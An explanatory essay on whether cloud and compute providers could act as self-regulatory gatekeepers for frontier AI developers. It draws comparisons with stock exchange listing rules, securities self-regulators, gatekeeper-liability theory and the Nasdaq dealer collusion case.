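# Could Cloud and Compute Providers Act as Self-Regulatory Gatekeepers for Frontier AI?

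## Exchanges, self-regulators and compute providers: what each one controls

Compute providers supply the hardware on which developers train and run AI models, usually by renting it out through data centres. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, need so much hardware that some leading developers own almost none of what they use. Because these developers depend on compute providers, one proposal in AI governance is that providers could refuse to serve any developer that fails to meet safety requirements for testing, security or safeguards. Providers would then act as gatekeepers, private parties that can prevent misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs.

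Finance has the longest record of using private gatekeepers and self-regulators. Stock exchanges set conditions for the companies they list, and private bodies write and enforce many of the rules for US stockbrokers.

### Exchanges and listing rules

A stock exchange runs a market where companies can list their shares. A listed company can raise money from the public, its shareholders can easily sell their shares, and everyone can see the share price. In return, the company pays fees and accepts the exchange's listing rules.

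Investor.gov's entry *Listing Standards* separates these rules into initial and continued standards. Initial standards, such as a minimum market value and number of shareholders, apply before trading begins, and continued standards apply for as long as the company stays listed. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) says on its *Initial Listings* page that a group inside its regulatory arm reviews each applicant's financial strength, governance and suitability for the market. A company that later falls short often faces suspension and delisting proceedings, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Delisting, the removal of a company's shares from the exchange, is the heaviest penalty an exchange has for a listed company. People can still trade the shares, because unlisted shares may trade on other marketplaces, which may have other requirements, according to *Listing Standards* (2024), a note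 from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises exchanges.

Frontier developers have begun to encounter these rules. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, includes an application to list on Nasdaq. Anthropic's founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the exchange's governance requirements. Listing rules can govern much of how a company runs itself, but the exchange also writes the exemptions to them.

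### Self-regulatory organizations

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. Under US securities law, the SEC supervises this work. Most SROs get their powers from Congress and financial regulators, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025). The paper distinguishes exchanges, which can make and enforce rules, from specialised SROs that also decide disputes. The best-known SRO that is not an exchange is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers.

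Like an SRO, a trade association has members, a board and perhaps a code of conduct. But it mainly represents the industry, and a member that dislikes the code can usually resign and stay in business. An SRO's rules, by contrast, are backed by law. A government agency answers to elected officials and is funded by public money or fees set under statute, while an SRO draws its budget, and usually part of its board, from the industry it polices. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* describes self-regulation as a public/private partnership in which the SEC kept watch and occasionally wielded a "big stick".

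### Who supplies frontier compute

A modern AI data centre holds tens of thousands of specialised chips. Building one costs so much up front that developers often rent computing power instead, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The largest cloud providers, called hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Neoclouds are newer, smaller firms, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, that mainly rent out AI chips.

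Developers vary widely in how much they depend on compute providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The median estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent nearly everything, and together they accounted for a little under half of the total of these medians. Google and Meta own enormous fleets of chips, and SpaceX has its own data centres and rents out part of their capacity to Anthropic and Google. The estimates have wide error ranges, but even allowing for that, controls that apply only when a provider rents compute to a separate developer would miss much of the frontier, because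 the provider and the developer are often the same company.

### Renting a large cluster

Ordinary cloud customers pay by the hour and leave when they like, but a frontier developer contracts years ahead for blocks of capacity that the provider often still has to build and power. Anthropic's share offering has made its contracts unusually visible. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimum payments from the amended filing of November 2026, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains how the agreements can end.

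| Supplier | Commitment | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not remedy it |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not remedy it |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | for Microsoft's unremedied breach, or block by block for capacity it has not delivered |
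| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the three hyperscalers their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. The length of such contracts matters at least as much as their size to a provider that wants to add a safety condition. Unless the contract already allows new conditions, the provider would need the customer's consent or have to wait for renewal, which could be seven to ten years away. The SpaceX agreements are different because SpaceX can also leave on 90 days' notice, without proving a breach. The arrangement has also grown quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described a contract in May worth little more than a third of the October ceiling.

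Developers are also trying to depend less on cloud providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic Direct, a plan for the company's own data centres, with $125.2 billion of rent over five-year leases. Under this plan, outside partners still secure the land and power, manage the buildings and lease the compute to Anthropic. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported OpenAI's lease in August. At the end of 2025, all of OpenAI's compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts. Another company could still turn the machines off, but it may be a property company or an equipment lessor with no experience of judging AI models.

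### Kraakman's account of gatekeepers

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) sets out the standard theory of when to enlist such third parties. It examines the liability of parties who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it, but can disrupt it "by withholding their cooperation". A typical example is an accountant who refuses to sign off fraudulent accounts. The law gives accountants a reason to refuse by penalizing those who sign.

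Kraakman did not think this was always a good idea. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought it made sense to compel a gatekeeper:

1. There is serious misconduct that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
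4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper that must suspect everyone becomes slower and more expensive for honest customers.

Compute meets parts of this test fairly well. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that large-scale AI development is hard to hide, that owners can physically deny chips to a user, that compute is easy to measure, and that few firms supply it. They add that some harms could be too large for anyone to compensate. Penalties after the fact will not deter in such cases, which satisfies Kraakman's condition 1. But they caution that a given capability needs less compute as algorithms and chips improve, and that some specialised models with dangerous capabilities may never need much.

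Condition 2 is a bigger problem for a voluntary scheme. Kraakman was writing about liability, and the argument for it assumes that gatekeepers lack sufficient reason to act on their own. Nobody would need to compel compute providers that already had strong reasons to turn away unsafe developers, but it is hard to see why providers without those reasons would write strict rules for themselves. A defender of self-regulation can reply that incentives are rarely all or nothing, and that fear of scandal or of harsher government rules may produce some discipline. The securities industry has supplied plenty of evidence on how much discipline such fears produce in practice.

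Gatekeepers also differ in how much they do. As Zittrain summarises Kraakman's terms, a whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple criteria, and a chaperone monitors and influences a client through a long relationship. A gatekeeper acts as a bouncer when it checks a customer's name against a list, and as a chaperone when it judges whether a developer has tested a model properly, which is far more expensive.

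Careful monitoring can even expose a gatekeeper to liability. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s. In the first, a court regarded the online service CompuServe as a passive conduit and did not hold it liable for what a user had posted. In the second, Prodigy was held responsible as a publisher because it screened its message boards, and the court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996, but a cloud firm's lawyers could still conclude that examining a customer's work too closely is a legal risk.

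Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists further weaknesses in the corporate setting. Gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, they depend financially on the clients they monitor, and gaps can open between them when several work on one transaction. Tuch supports a duty to report suspicions to a regulator in exchange for immunity, modelled on money-laundering rules, although the scope of the immunity is hard to set. Broad immunity would let a gatekeeper file a report and stop looking, while narrow immunity would make the report just another burden.

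### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

The phrase "self-regulatory gatekeeper" can describe at least three different things when the gatekeeper is a compute provider.

Under unilateral terms, one provider writes safety conditions into its own contracts and enforces them alone. It can do this immediately, at least with new customers. But it can also waive the conditions for a customer it does not want to lose, and other providers remain free to serve any customer it refuses.

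Under joint self-regulation, providers form a body that sets common conditions, and each member agrees to refuse developers that do not meet them. A refused developer then has fewer providers from which to get compute. But an agreement among competitors not to serve certain customers could be challenged under antitrust law, so the body probably needs some legal authority as well as its members' cooperation.

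Under delegated enforcement, a government or another outside body decides what counts as safe, and the provider checks compliance and acts on that body's behalf. Airlines already do this when they verify passengers' identities and deny boarding for specified violations, as do banks when they block illicit transfers. Heim and colleagues propose this role for compute providers, who would serve as securers, record keepers, verifiers and sometimes enforcers of rules on AI. In *The New Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Rory Van Loo describes a wider trend toward such enforcement, in which firms must reserve a contractual right to inspect the companies they deal with and must pressure or punish violators.

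An exchange drafts its own listing rules, is legally a self-regulatory organization, and enforces some requirements, such as those on audit committees, that federal law obliges it to adopt. FINRA is an imperfect comparison for a compute provider because its rules govern its members, the brokers, while a developer that rents compute is the provider's customer, much as a listed company is a customer of the exchange. A provider's safety conditions would be self-regulation in the literal sense only if the provider also builds frontier models, as Google, Meta and SpaceX do.

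### Five questions for any gatekeeper

Kraakman's conditions and Tuch's list of weaknesses reduce to five questions that apply equally to an exchange, a brokers' SRO and a cloud firm.

1. Can the gatekeeper detect a breach? A data-centre operator knows how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when. It cannot tell from this whether the customer ran a particular safety test.
2. Does refusal hurt? Delisting costs a company its main market. Losing compute could be worse, since Anthropic's own filing, as Forlini reports, makes the company's ability to develop and deploy frontier models depend on access to ever more of it.
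3. Does the gatekeeper profit from being lax? Exchanges earn listing fees and cloud firms earn rent. By Sean's arithmetic, Anthropic's minimum payments alone average about $34 billion a year across Google, Amazon and Microsoft.
4. Can the customer go elsewhere? Anthropic already spreads its work over several suppliers, using software that assigns jobs to different makes of chip. It can also buy at short notice, at a price: Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the company's third-quarter loss to such purchases. Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI compute is not in the hands of the top labs, though their share may rise sharply within a few years.
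5. Who checks the gatekeeper? An exchange has to file its rules with the SEC, which can punish it for failing to enforce them. No US agency has that standing over the terms on which a cloud firm accepts or refuses a customer, and Van Loo warns that badly designed private enforcement creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

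## Stock exchange listing rules under competition, from the 1920s to today

Stock exchanges set conditions for listed companies long before a federal agency supervised them, and they had a commercial reason. Investors who cannot tell sound companies from unsound ones will pay less for the shares of both. If an exchange admits only companies with reliable accounts, investors can pay more for the shares it lists, and those companies can raise money more cheaply. Good companies then seek a listing and accept its rules and fees. *Relational Enforcement of Stock Exchange Rules* (Min and Jin, 2021) describes early listing standards as partly a marketing device for attracting investors.

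In *The Exchange as Regulator* (1997), the legal scholar Paul Mahoney argued for self-regulation on the grounds that competing exchanges should have strong incentives to offer the protections investors value, such as disclosure requirements and rules against market manipulation. Policymakers in the 1930s had rejected that view, believing that exchanges served their own members, the brokers, at investors' expense.

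The best-known figures supporting the optimistic view come from the economist George Benston, who in 1973 examined what NYSE companies had published before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. That law created the SEC and was the first federal law to require audited accounts. He found that outside accountants already audited 82% of NYSE companies in 1926 and 94% by 1934.

Those numbers show that most of the country's leading companies accepted audits without a federal law, but the law may still have had an effect. The economists Binz and Graham found that companies' earnings reports became more informative after the Act, especially at firms that had withheld disclosure before it.

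Another test came in 1964, when Congress extended mandatory disclosure to companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. A study published by the Cato Institute compared newly covered companies with similar ones on the NYSE and the American Stock Exchange (Amex). While Congress was debating the law and companies were starting to comply, shares in the newly covered group did between 11.5 and 22.1% better than expected. Investors evidently valued the information, yet these companies had not volunteered it. One plausible reason is that managers decide what to disclose and where to list, and their interests sometimes differ from those of shareholders.

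An exchange may also prefer not to look for violations of its rules. Min and Jin cite the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, who pointed out that an exchange would most like the public to believe that nobody breaks its rules. Every violation it uncovers undermines that belief. Min and Jin think that not looking would be dangerous, because one big scandal can do more damage than a hundred minor violations.

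Mahoney later conceded in *Public and Private Rule Making in Securities Markets* that government agencies have a clear advantage in investigating and punishing wrongdoing, and proposed that exchanges write most of the rules while the SEC enforces them. Delegated enforcement by compute providers would reverse these roles, with the government writing the rules and the providers checking compliance.

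### One share, one vote

*The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4* (Bainbridge, 1991) traces the history of a listing rule that many managers would have liked to escape, and that the NYSE kept for sixty years before giving it up.

In the 1920s a growing number of companies sold non-voting shares to the public. The carmaker Dodge Brothers raised $130 million by selling bonds, preferred shares and non-voting common shares, while an investment bank controlled the company through voting shares that had cost it only $2.25 million. The NYSE agreed to list Dodge in 1925. After a public outcry, it announced in January 1926 that it would "give careful thought to the matter of voting control". By 1940 it had banned non-voting common shares outright. It also, in effect, refused companies with two classes of common shares with unequal votes, though it made an exception for Ford in 1956.

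The policy worked for a long time. One survey found only thirty companies with non-voting or dual-class common shares on US markets between 1940 and 1978. The Great Depression had helped end the practice, but Bainbridge thinks the NYSE's refusal was almost certainly the main reason it stayed rare. Companies accepted the rule because no other market offered the same benefits. Shares listed on the NYSE were easier to buy and sell, which probably lowered a company's cost of capital, and a listing brought prestige to the company and its managers.

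The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a self-regulatory body for brokers, started Nasdaq in 1971 as a computer network for share quotations. Nasdaq made trading outside the exchanges much easier, and more and more companies that qualified for the NYSE chose to stay on Nasdaq. One study found that moving to the NYSE no longer produced a statistically significant gain in a company's share price.

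By the early 1980s the three main markets had different rules on shareholder voting. The NYSE required one vote per share. Amex banned non-voting shares but allowed share classes with unequal votes if the weaker class could elect at least a quarter of the board. On other matters, a share of the stronger class could carry no more than ten times the votes of a share of the weaker class. Nasdaq had no voting rule.

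Managers now had a strong reason to want unequal votes, because hostile takeovers had become common and a manager who controlled the votes could block one. In a typical plan, the company gave its shareholders a new class of shares with ten votes each. Holders had to convert these shares into ordinary ones before selling them to outsiders. As other investors converted and sold over the years, managers, who kept their shares, gained a growing proportion of the votes without investing more money.

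In 1984, General Motors planned to pay for its acquisition of Electronic Data Systems partly with a new class of shares carrying half a vote each. Under its own rules, the NYSE should have delisted General Motors. But General Motors and the publisher Dow Jones threatened to move to Nasdaq, according to *Down and Out in the Stock Market* (Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio, 2003). The NYSE suspended enforcement of the rule and appointed a committee.

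The NYSE was unusually frank about its retreat from one share, one vote in *Proposed Rules Changes* (Buck, 1986), a filing its secretary submitted to the SEC. The committee had surveyed more than 3,200 people and organisations connected with the exchange. Only 13% replied, and most of them favoured relaxing the rule. In 1985 the exchange told Congress that it still believed in the rule as a matter of philosophy, but that competition might "preclude the Exchange from unilaterally retaining" it. By 1986 its board had concluded that the exchange could no longer be expected to keep the rule alone. The board proposed to allow unequal voting rights at public companies if a majority of independent directors approved, and if public shareholders holding a majority of the votes not held by insiders also approved.

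Mahoney's argument is consistent with part of this history. Some investors may not have cared much about votes, in which case the NYSE was dropping a rule with little value to its customers. But the exchange said it was acting because it could not remain the only strict market, not because investors had lost interest. The rule limited managers, who also chose where to list. A compute provider would be in a similar position if it imposed a safety condition on a large developer that could move its work to another cloud.

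### The SEC's attempt to impose a common rule

In December 1986 Amex also asked the SEC for permission to drop its partial limits on unequal voting rights, but it withdrew the request the following April. Meanwhile, SEC staff were trying to persuade the NYSE, Amex and the NASD to adopt similar rules voluntarily. An earlier effort had failed in 1985, and Bainbridge reports that the 1987 talks also collapsed, reportedly because Amex resisted.

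The SEC then wrote a rule itself, adopting Rule 19c-4 in July 1988. The rule barred exchanges and Nasdaq from listing a company that took away or reduced its existing shareholders' voting rights. It applied even if the shareholders had approved the change, because the SEC believed that scattered shareholders could vote for a plan that left them worse off. A company could still go public with two classes of shares, because it had no public shareholders yet whose voting rights could be reduced.

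The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, challenged the rule in court and won. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the SEC could review any exchange rule. But the SEC could amend exchange rules on its own initiative only for certain purposes, the broadest of which was to further the aims of the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC argued that fair voting was one of those aims. The judges replied that Congress had mainly wanted shareholders to have good information before they voted, and had left the distribution of votes to the states.

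The SEC also argued that it was unfair for exchanges to compete for listings by lowering their standards. The D.C. Circuit recognised this as a "race to the bottom" argument and rejected it because it had no obvious stopping point. If access to national capital markets could justify a rule on votes, it could justify a rule on almost anything a listed company did, and the SEC could create a federal corporate law without asking Congress. The court also dismissed the SEC's attempt to find support in a clause about equal regulation of markets.

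The judges said that an exchange uses governmental authority delegated by Congress when it fines or expels a broker. When it delists a company, they said, it may be enforcing its standards in some sense, but it is not using governmental authority to regulate the company. By the same reasoning, a cloud firm that refused a developer under its own contract terms would be acting as a private business. A government would need a law giving it the power to dictate those terms, and supervising the cloud firm in other respects might not be enough.

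The ruling did not immediately return standards to their earlier low. The NYSE kept Rule 19c-4, which it had already copied into its own rulebook, and the NASD adopted the same standard for the larger companies on Nasdaq. Both evidently gave some weight to a reputation for fairness or to avoiding another round of federal intervention. But the three markets still lacked a common rule.

The SEC approved a uniform rule for the NYSE, Amex and the NASD in December 1994. The SEC (1994) said in its approval order that the three had proposed the policy independently. This is hard to reconcile with a client memo that the lawyer Martin Lipton (1994) wrote that February. He reported that the SEC had asked all three to adopt a uniform rule, and he quoted a text almost identical to the one they later filed.

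The new rule again protected existing shareholders from losing votes, with several concessions to companies:

- A company could go public with unequal classes of shares and later issue more of the high-vote class.
- Companies that already had structures the new rule would forbid could keep them.
- Foreign companies could follow the law of their home country.

These terms were much looser than the NYSE's old policy, and a pension fund for Houston firefighters complained to the SEC that they were too weak. But the rule had a strong enforcement clause. If one market delisted a company for breaking the voting rule, the other two would not list it. They would also generally refuse a company that had left its exchange voluntarily to make a forbidden change. The markets agreed to honour each other's interpretations, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient one.

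The SEC saw no undue harm to competition, because the rule set a minimum and each market could still be stricter. In practice the agreement solved the problem General Motors had exposed. Reaching it took about a decade, two failed rounds of talks and persistent pressure from the SEC, which had the power to approve the result. But the standard had to be one that all three markets would accept, and it let founders keep control as long as they arranged this before the public bought shares.

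### Rules with and without a statute behind them

In the 1970s the SEC suggested to the NYSE that listed companies should have an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditor. The NYSE then proposed a rule requiring one, which the SEC approved in 1977. The D.C. Circuit quoted a scholar who called such hints from the SEC "regulation by raised eyebrow".

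After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress replaced informal pressure on the exchanges with a legal requirement. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ordered the SEC to make every exchange refuse to list companies whose audit committees didn't meet its requirements, and the SEC did so in Rule 10A-3 the following year. Every committee member must be independent, which among other things rules out taking consulting fees from the company. The committee itself must hire, pay and oversee the auditor. An exchange has to give a company a chance to correct a breach. Exchanges can still compete on price and service, but they cannot offer a weaker audit committee rule to win a listing.

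Nasdaq's board diversity rule had no such law behind it. The SEC approved the rule in August 2021. It required listed companies to disclose the gender, race and LGBTQ+ status of their directors, and to have two directors who met Nasdaq's definition of diverse or explain why they did not. In December 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the SEC's approval by nine votes to eight. The majority held that the SEC had not tied the rule closely enough to the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act.

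That decision is in tension with the 1990 one, in which the D.C. Circuit thought exchanges could adopt some listing rules unrelated to the Act's purposes because delisting a company involves no governmental power. The Fifth Circuit's approach makes it harder for an exchange to pursue wider social goals through rules that need the SEC's approval. A body that set safety conditions for AI developers under a federal agency's supervision would face the same risk if the statute behind it did not mention safety.

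### How exchanges use delisting

A gatekeeper has to enforce its rules as well as write them. By 2008, Macey and colleagues had counted more than 9,000 companies that had left US stock markets since 1995, almost half of them involuntarily. To study the effects of forced exits, they examined the NYSE's 2002 delistings. Of the 63 they found, 57 moved to the Pink Sheets, a lightly regulated quotation service with no listing standards. They dropped two of these because of too little data or trading, leaving a sample of 55 that included Enron and Global Crossing.

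| Measure | On the NYSE | On the Pink Sheets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share price, last day and first day | $0.95 | $0.48 |
| Average gap between buying and selling prices, 60 trading days, as a share of price | 5.9% | 16.9% |

Prices also swung more than twice as much after the move. Delisting clearly hurts, but the fall in price overstates the damage caused by losing the exchange, because these companies were already in deep trouble and investors may have learned from the announcement that things were even worse than they had thought. People also kept trading the shares. Average volume on the first day was just over 2 million shares, although a few large companies accounted for most of that.

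The NYSE applied its rules unevenly. It could delist a company whose average share price stayed below $1 for 30 trading days. Bethlehem Steel stayed listed for 154 trading days after it first broke that rule, while Mutual Risk Management stayed listed for only one. Global Crossing lost its listing the day after it filed for bankruptcy, but Owens Corning kept trading for more than two years after its own filing. Macey and colleagues found no significant difference by company size, as there might have been if the NYSE were protecting its largest companies. They suggested that the exchange was ambivalent about enforcing its own standards.

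The cause in almost all of these cases was a low share price, low market value or bankruptcy. Delistings for bad corporate governance were rare, partly because shareholders lose money when an exchange delists a company for rules its managers broke. A compute provider would face a similar difficulty, since cutting off a developer would also cut off the businesses and individuals who use that developer's models.

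Min and Jin studied milder forms of enforcement. They collected 838 enforcement actions that exchanges took in 2019 and interviewed lawyers about the process. Exchanges mostly caught companies that had missed numerical requirements such as the $1 minimum share price, while companies usually reported their own governance breaches before the exchange noticed them. Exchanges often gave companies more time to comply and seldom delisted them. FINRA can punish brokers with fines and other penalties between a warning and expulsion, but the NYSE has few penalties for listed companies between a public reprimand and suspension or delisting.

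Despite this leniency, Min and Jin found virtually no breaches when they checked the boards of more than a thousand large companies against the governance rules. They compare an exchange to a police officer who patrols the same road every day. Drivers who expect to meet the officer again have a reason to stay on good terms, in case they need leniency later. Similarly, a company that behaves well for years builds up goodwill with its exchange, and the distant threat of delisting may be enough to make it follow the rules.

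The SEC's disclosure requirements and the voting guidelines of firms that advise shareholders also push companies to comply. Board membership is easy to check because companies publish it, though Min and Jin acknowledge that some violations may stay hidden. A developer's long relationship with its cloud provider could produce similar cooperation on visible conditions, such as publishing a safety policy. There is less reason to expect it on conditions that outsiders cannot easily check, such as testing a dangerous capability thoroughly.

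In the latest changes, which the SEC approved in January 2025, both main exchanges tightened their $1 minimum price rules. Nasdaq now suspends trading in a company whose shares have stayed below $1 for 360 days, even if the company is appealing. If a company merges its shares to lift their price and falls below $1 again within a year, both exchanges deny it the usual recovery period. These rules fall mostly on small, failing companies, and an exchange loses little when they leave. The exchanges had much more to lose in 1984, when General Motors broke a listing rule.

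Macey and colleagues thought that a change in ownership made the problem worse. The NYSE and Nasdaq once belonged to brokers' organisations but are now parts of companies that answer to shareholders. After similar changes, Britain and Germany moved listing and delisting decisions from the exchange to a government regulator because their governments worried that a profit-seeking exchange might not act in the interests of the wider market.

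### Who benefits from the rules

Listing rules protect investors, and an exchange depends on investors' trust. If fraud becomes common among its listed companies, investors trade less or demand lower prices, companies find the listing less useful, and the exchange earns less. This effect is slow and imperfect, and it wasn't enough to preserve the one-share, one-vote rule, but it gives an exchange a direct commercial reason to protect investors.

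A compute provider has a much weaker link to the people AI safety conditions would protect. Its customers are developers and other businesses, who want ample, reliable capacity at low prices. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers, most of the victims would have no contract with the provider and no say in where the developer rented its chips, so they could not punish a lax provider by going elsewhere. The provider might still fear lawsuits, bad publicity or new laws, but its sales would not necessarily suffer.

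Providers have more incentive to impose some conditions than others. Developers want to protect their models from theft, so a provider that requires strong security can present it as a benefit to them, much as the NYSE once presented reliable accounts as a benefit to investors. A requirement to delay training until a model passes a safety test mainly benefits third parties, while the developer bears the cost and the provider may lose rental income.

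## Nasdaq dealers and New York specialists: when exchanges failed to police their own members

An exchange has a commercial reason to keep its market honest because it depends on investors' trust. But it also has to discipline the firms that trade there, and until about 2000 those firms usually owned it. In the early 1990s, dealers on Nasdaq kept investors' trading costs artificially high while the NASD, which owned the market and regulated the dealers, failed to investigate. Between 1999 and 2003, the specialist firms that ran trading on the NYSE floor repeatedly traded at their customers' expense, and for most of that time the exchange responded with warning letters and small fines.

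### How Nasdaq dealers made money

Nasdaq had no trading floor and no central auction. Customers traded with dealers, called market makers, who each posted a price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell it. Dealers earned money from the difference. The SEC gave an example in its August 1996 report on the NASD, in which three dealers quote prices for the same share:

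| Dealer | Buys at | Sells at | Dealer's own spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $20.00 | $20.75 | $0.75 |
| B | $20.25 | $21.00 | $0.75 |
| C | $20.50 | $21.25 | $0.75 |

Dealer C offers the best price to customers who are selling, and dealer A offers the best price to customers who are buying. The gap between these two prices, here 25 cents, is the inside spread. It is a cost to investors, because anyone who bought a share and immediately sold it would lose that amount.

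Quotes for shares above $10 moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. A price of $20⅛ is an odd eighth, while $20¼ is an even one because it is two eighths. If every dealer used only even eighths, the inside spread could not fall below 25 cents.

Suppose dealers will buy a share at $20. An investor who buys 1,000 shares from them pays $20,125 if the spread is an eighth of a dollar and $20,250 if it is a quarter. The wider spread costs the investor an extra $125, or about 0.6% of the investment, on top of any commission. Large institutions could often negotiate a better price, but the SEC found that people trading 1,000 shares or fewer usually had to accept the quoted price.

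### The missing odd eighths

Nasdaq relied on competition to keep spreads narrow. The average stock had eleven dealers and some of the busiest had more than fifty, so one of them should usually have been willing to offer a slightly better price.

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of them, including Apple Computer and Lotus Development. According to Eisenbeiss (2002), in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*, the study compared the best buying and selling quotes from 1991 with quotes for 100 NYSE and Amex stocks with similar prices and market values. Odd eighths made up more than 40% of quotes on the two exchanges but less than 16% on Nasdaq. In the 70 stocks, odd-eighth quotes lasted less than two minutes on average, while even-eighth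 quotes lasted 20 to 35 minutes.

Christie and Schultz tested innocent explanations for the pattern and found that they could not account for it. Dealers, for example, need a wider spread on shares that are volatile or seldom traded, because they may be stuck with stock that falls in price, and traders may prefer round numbers because these make negotiation quicker. Christie and Schultz suspected implicit collusion, in which firms coordinate prices without an explicit agreement, but acknowledged that they had no conclusive proof.

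Newspapers reported on the study in May 1994, months before its publication. Richard Ketchum, the NASD's chief operating officer, called the study "irresponsible" and "slanderous" in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994). He did not dispute that spreads in these stocks were almost never below 25 cents, but said there were legitimate reasons for this.

The dealers' behaviour changed almost at once. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day. Publicity may not have been the only cause, since an NASD executive had met privately with dealers on 24 May and urged them to narrow their spreads. In either case,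 dealers' costs could hardly have halved in a week. The rest of the market changed more slowly.

### How so many dealers kept prices up

The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior economists, discussed the study and doubted that Nasdaq dealers could sustain effective collusion. The objection was reasonable, because economists usually expect price-fixing to collapse when there are many sellers and new ones can easily enter.

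SEC investigators later obtained thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines and questioned many of the traders. They learned that dealers followed a convention under which a dealer whose own spread in a stock was 75 cents or more was supposed to quote it only in even eighths of a dollar. To use odd eighths, the dealer was supposed to narrow its spread below 75 cents first, which meant taking more risk. Before May 1994, more than 90% of the US stocks in Nasdaq's main tier that cost over $10 fitted this pattern. Senior traders taught the convention to juniors as the professional way to quote.

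Dealers had little to gain from breaking the convention. Brokers generally sent customers' orders to a dealer they already had a relationship with, or one that paid them for the orders, and that dealer only had to match the best price on the screen. A dealer that offered a better price therefore attracted few extra orders, but reduced every dealer's earnings, including its own. Other dealers could see who had done it, and some made harassing phone calls or refused to trade with the offender. One trader said he had followed the convention as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted".

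Many of the same dealers quoted differently on Instinet, a private electronic network where quotes were anonymous and did not affect the prices that the public paid. There they used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks, and about 85% of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that wide spreads reflected the cost of dealing.

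*Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) also supports the SEC's account. It tracked 472 securities that moved from Nasdaq to other exchanges and found that spreads fell sharply where dealers had avoided odd-eighth quotes. Barclay was a paid consultant to investors suing the dealers, but the result agrees with evidence the SEC gathered separately.

### What the NASD knew

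The NASD had evidence of the convention four years before the newspapers did. In 1989 the NYSE wrote to a company listed on Nasdaq, pointing out that spreads were wider on Nasdaq and urging the company to move to the NYSE. The NASD's trading committee discussed the letter in June 1990. One member called the convention an "ethic", and two others said that anyone who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls about it. The committee decided to leave the matter to a New York traders' association, which had told traders in its newsletter a year earlier that breaking the convention was unethical.

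In 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memo that described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure on dealers, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The NASD's top managers received the memo but did not investigate. When *Forbes* magazine reported the complaining phone calls in 1993, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true." The NASD still publicly denied the problem in 1994 and paid for research to discredit the professors' study. Its contract with one outside economist let it block publication for $1,000.

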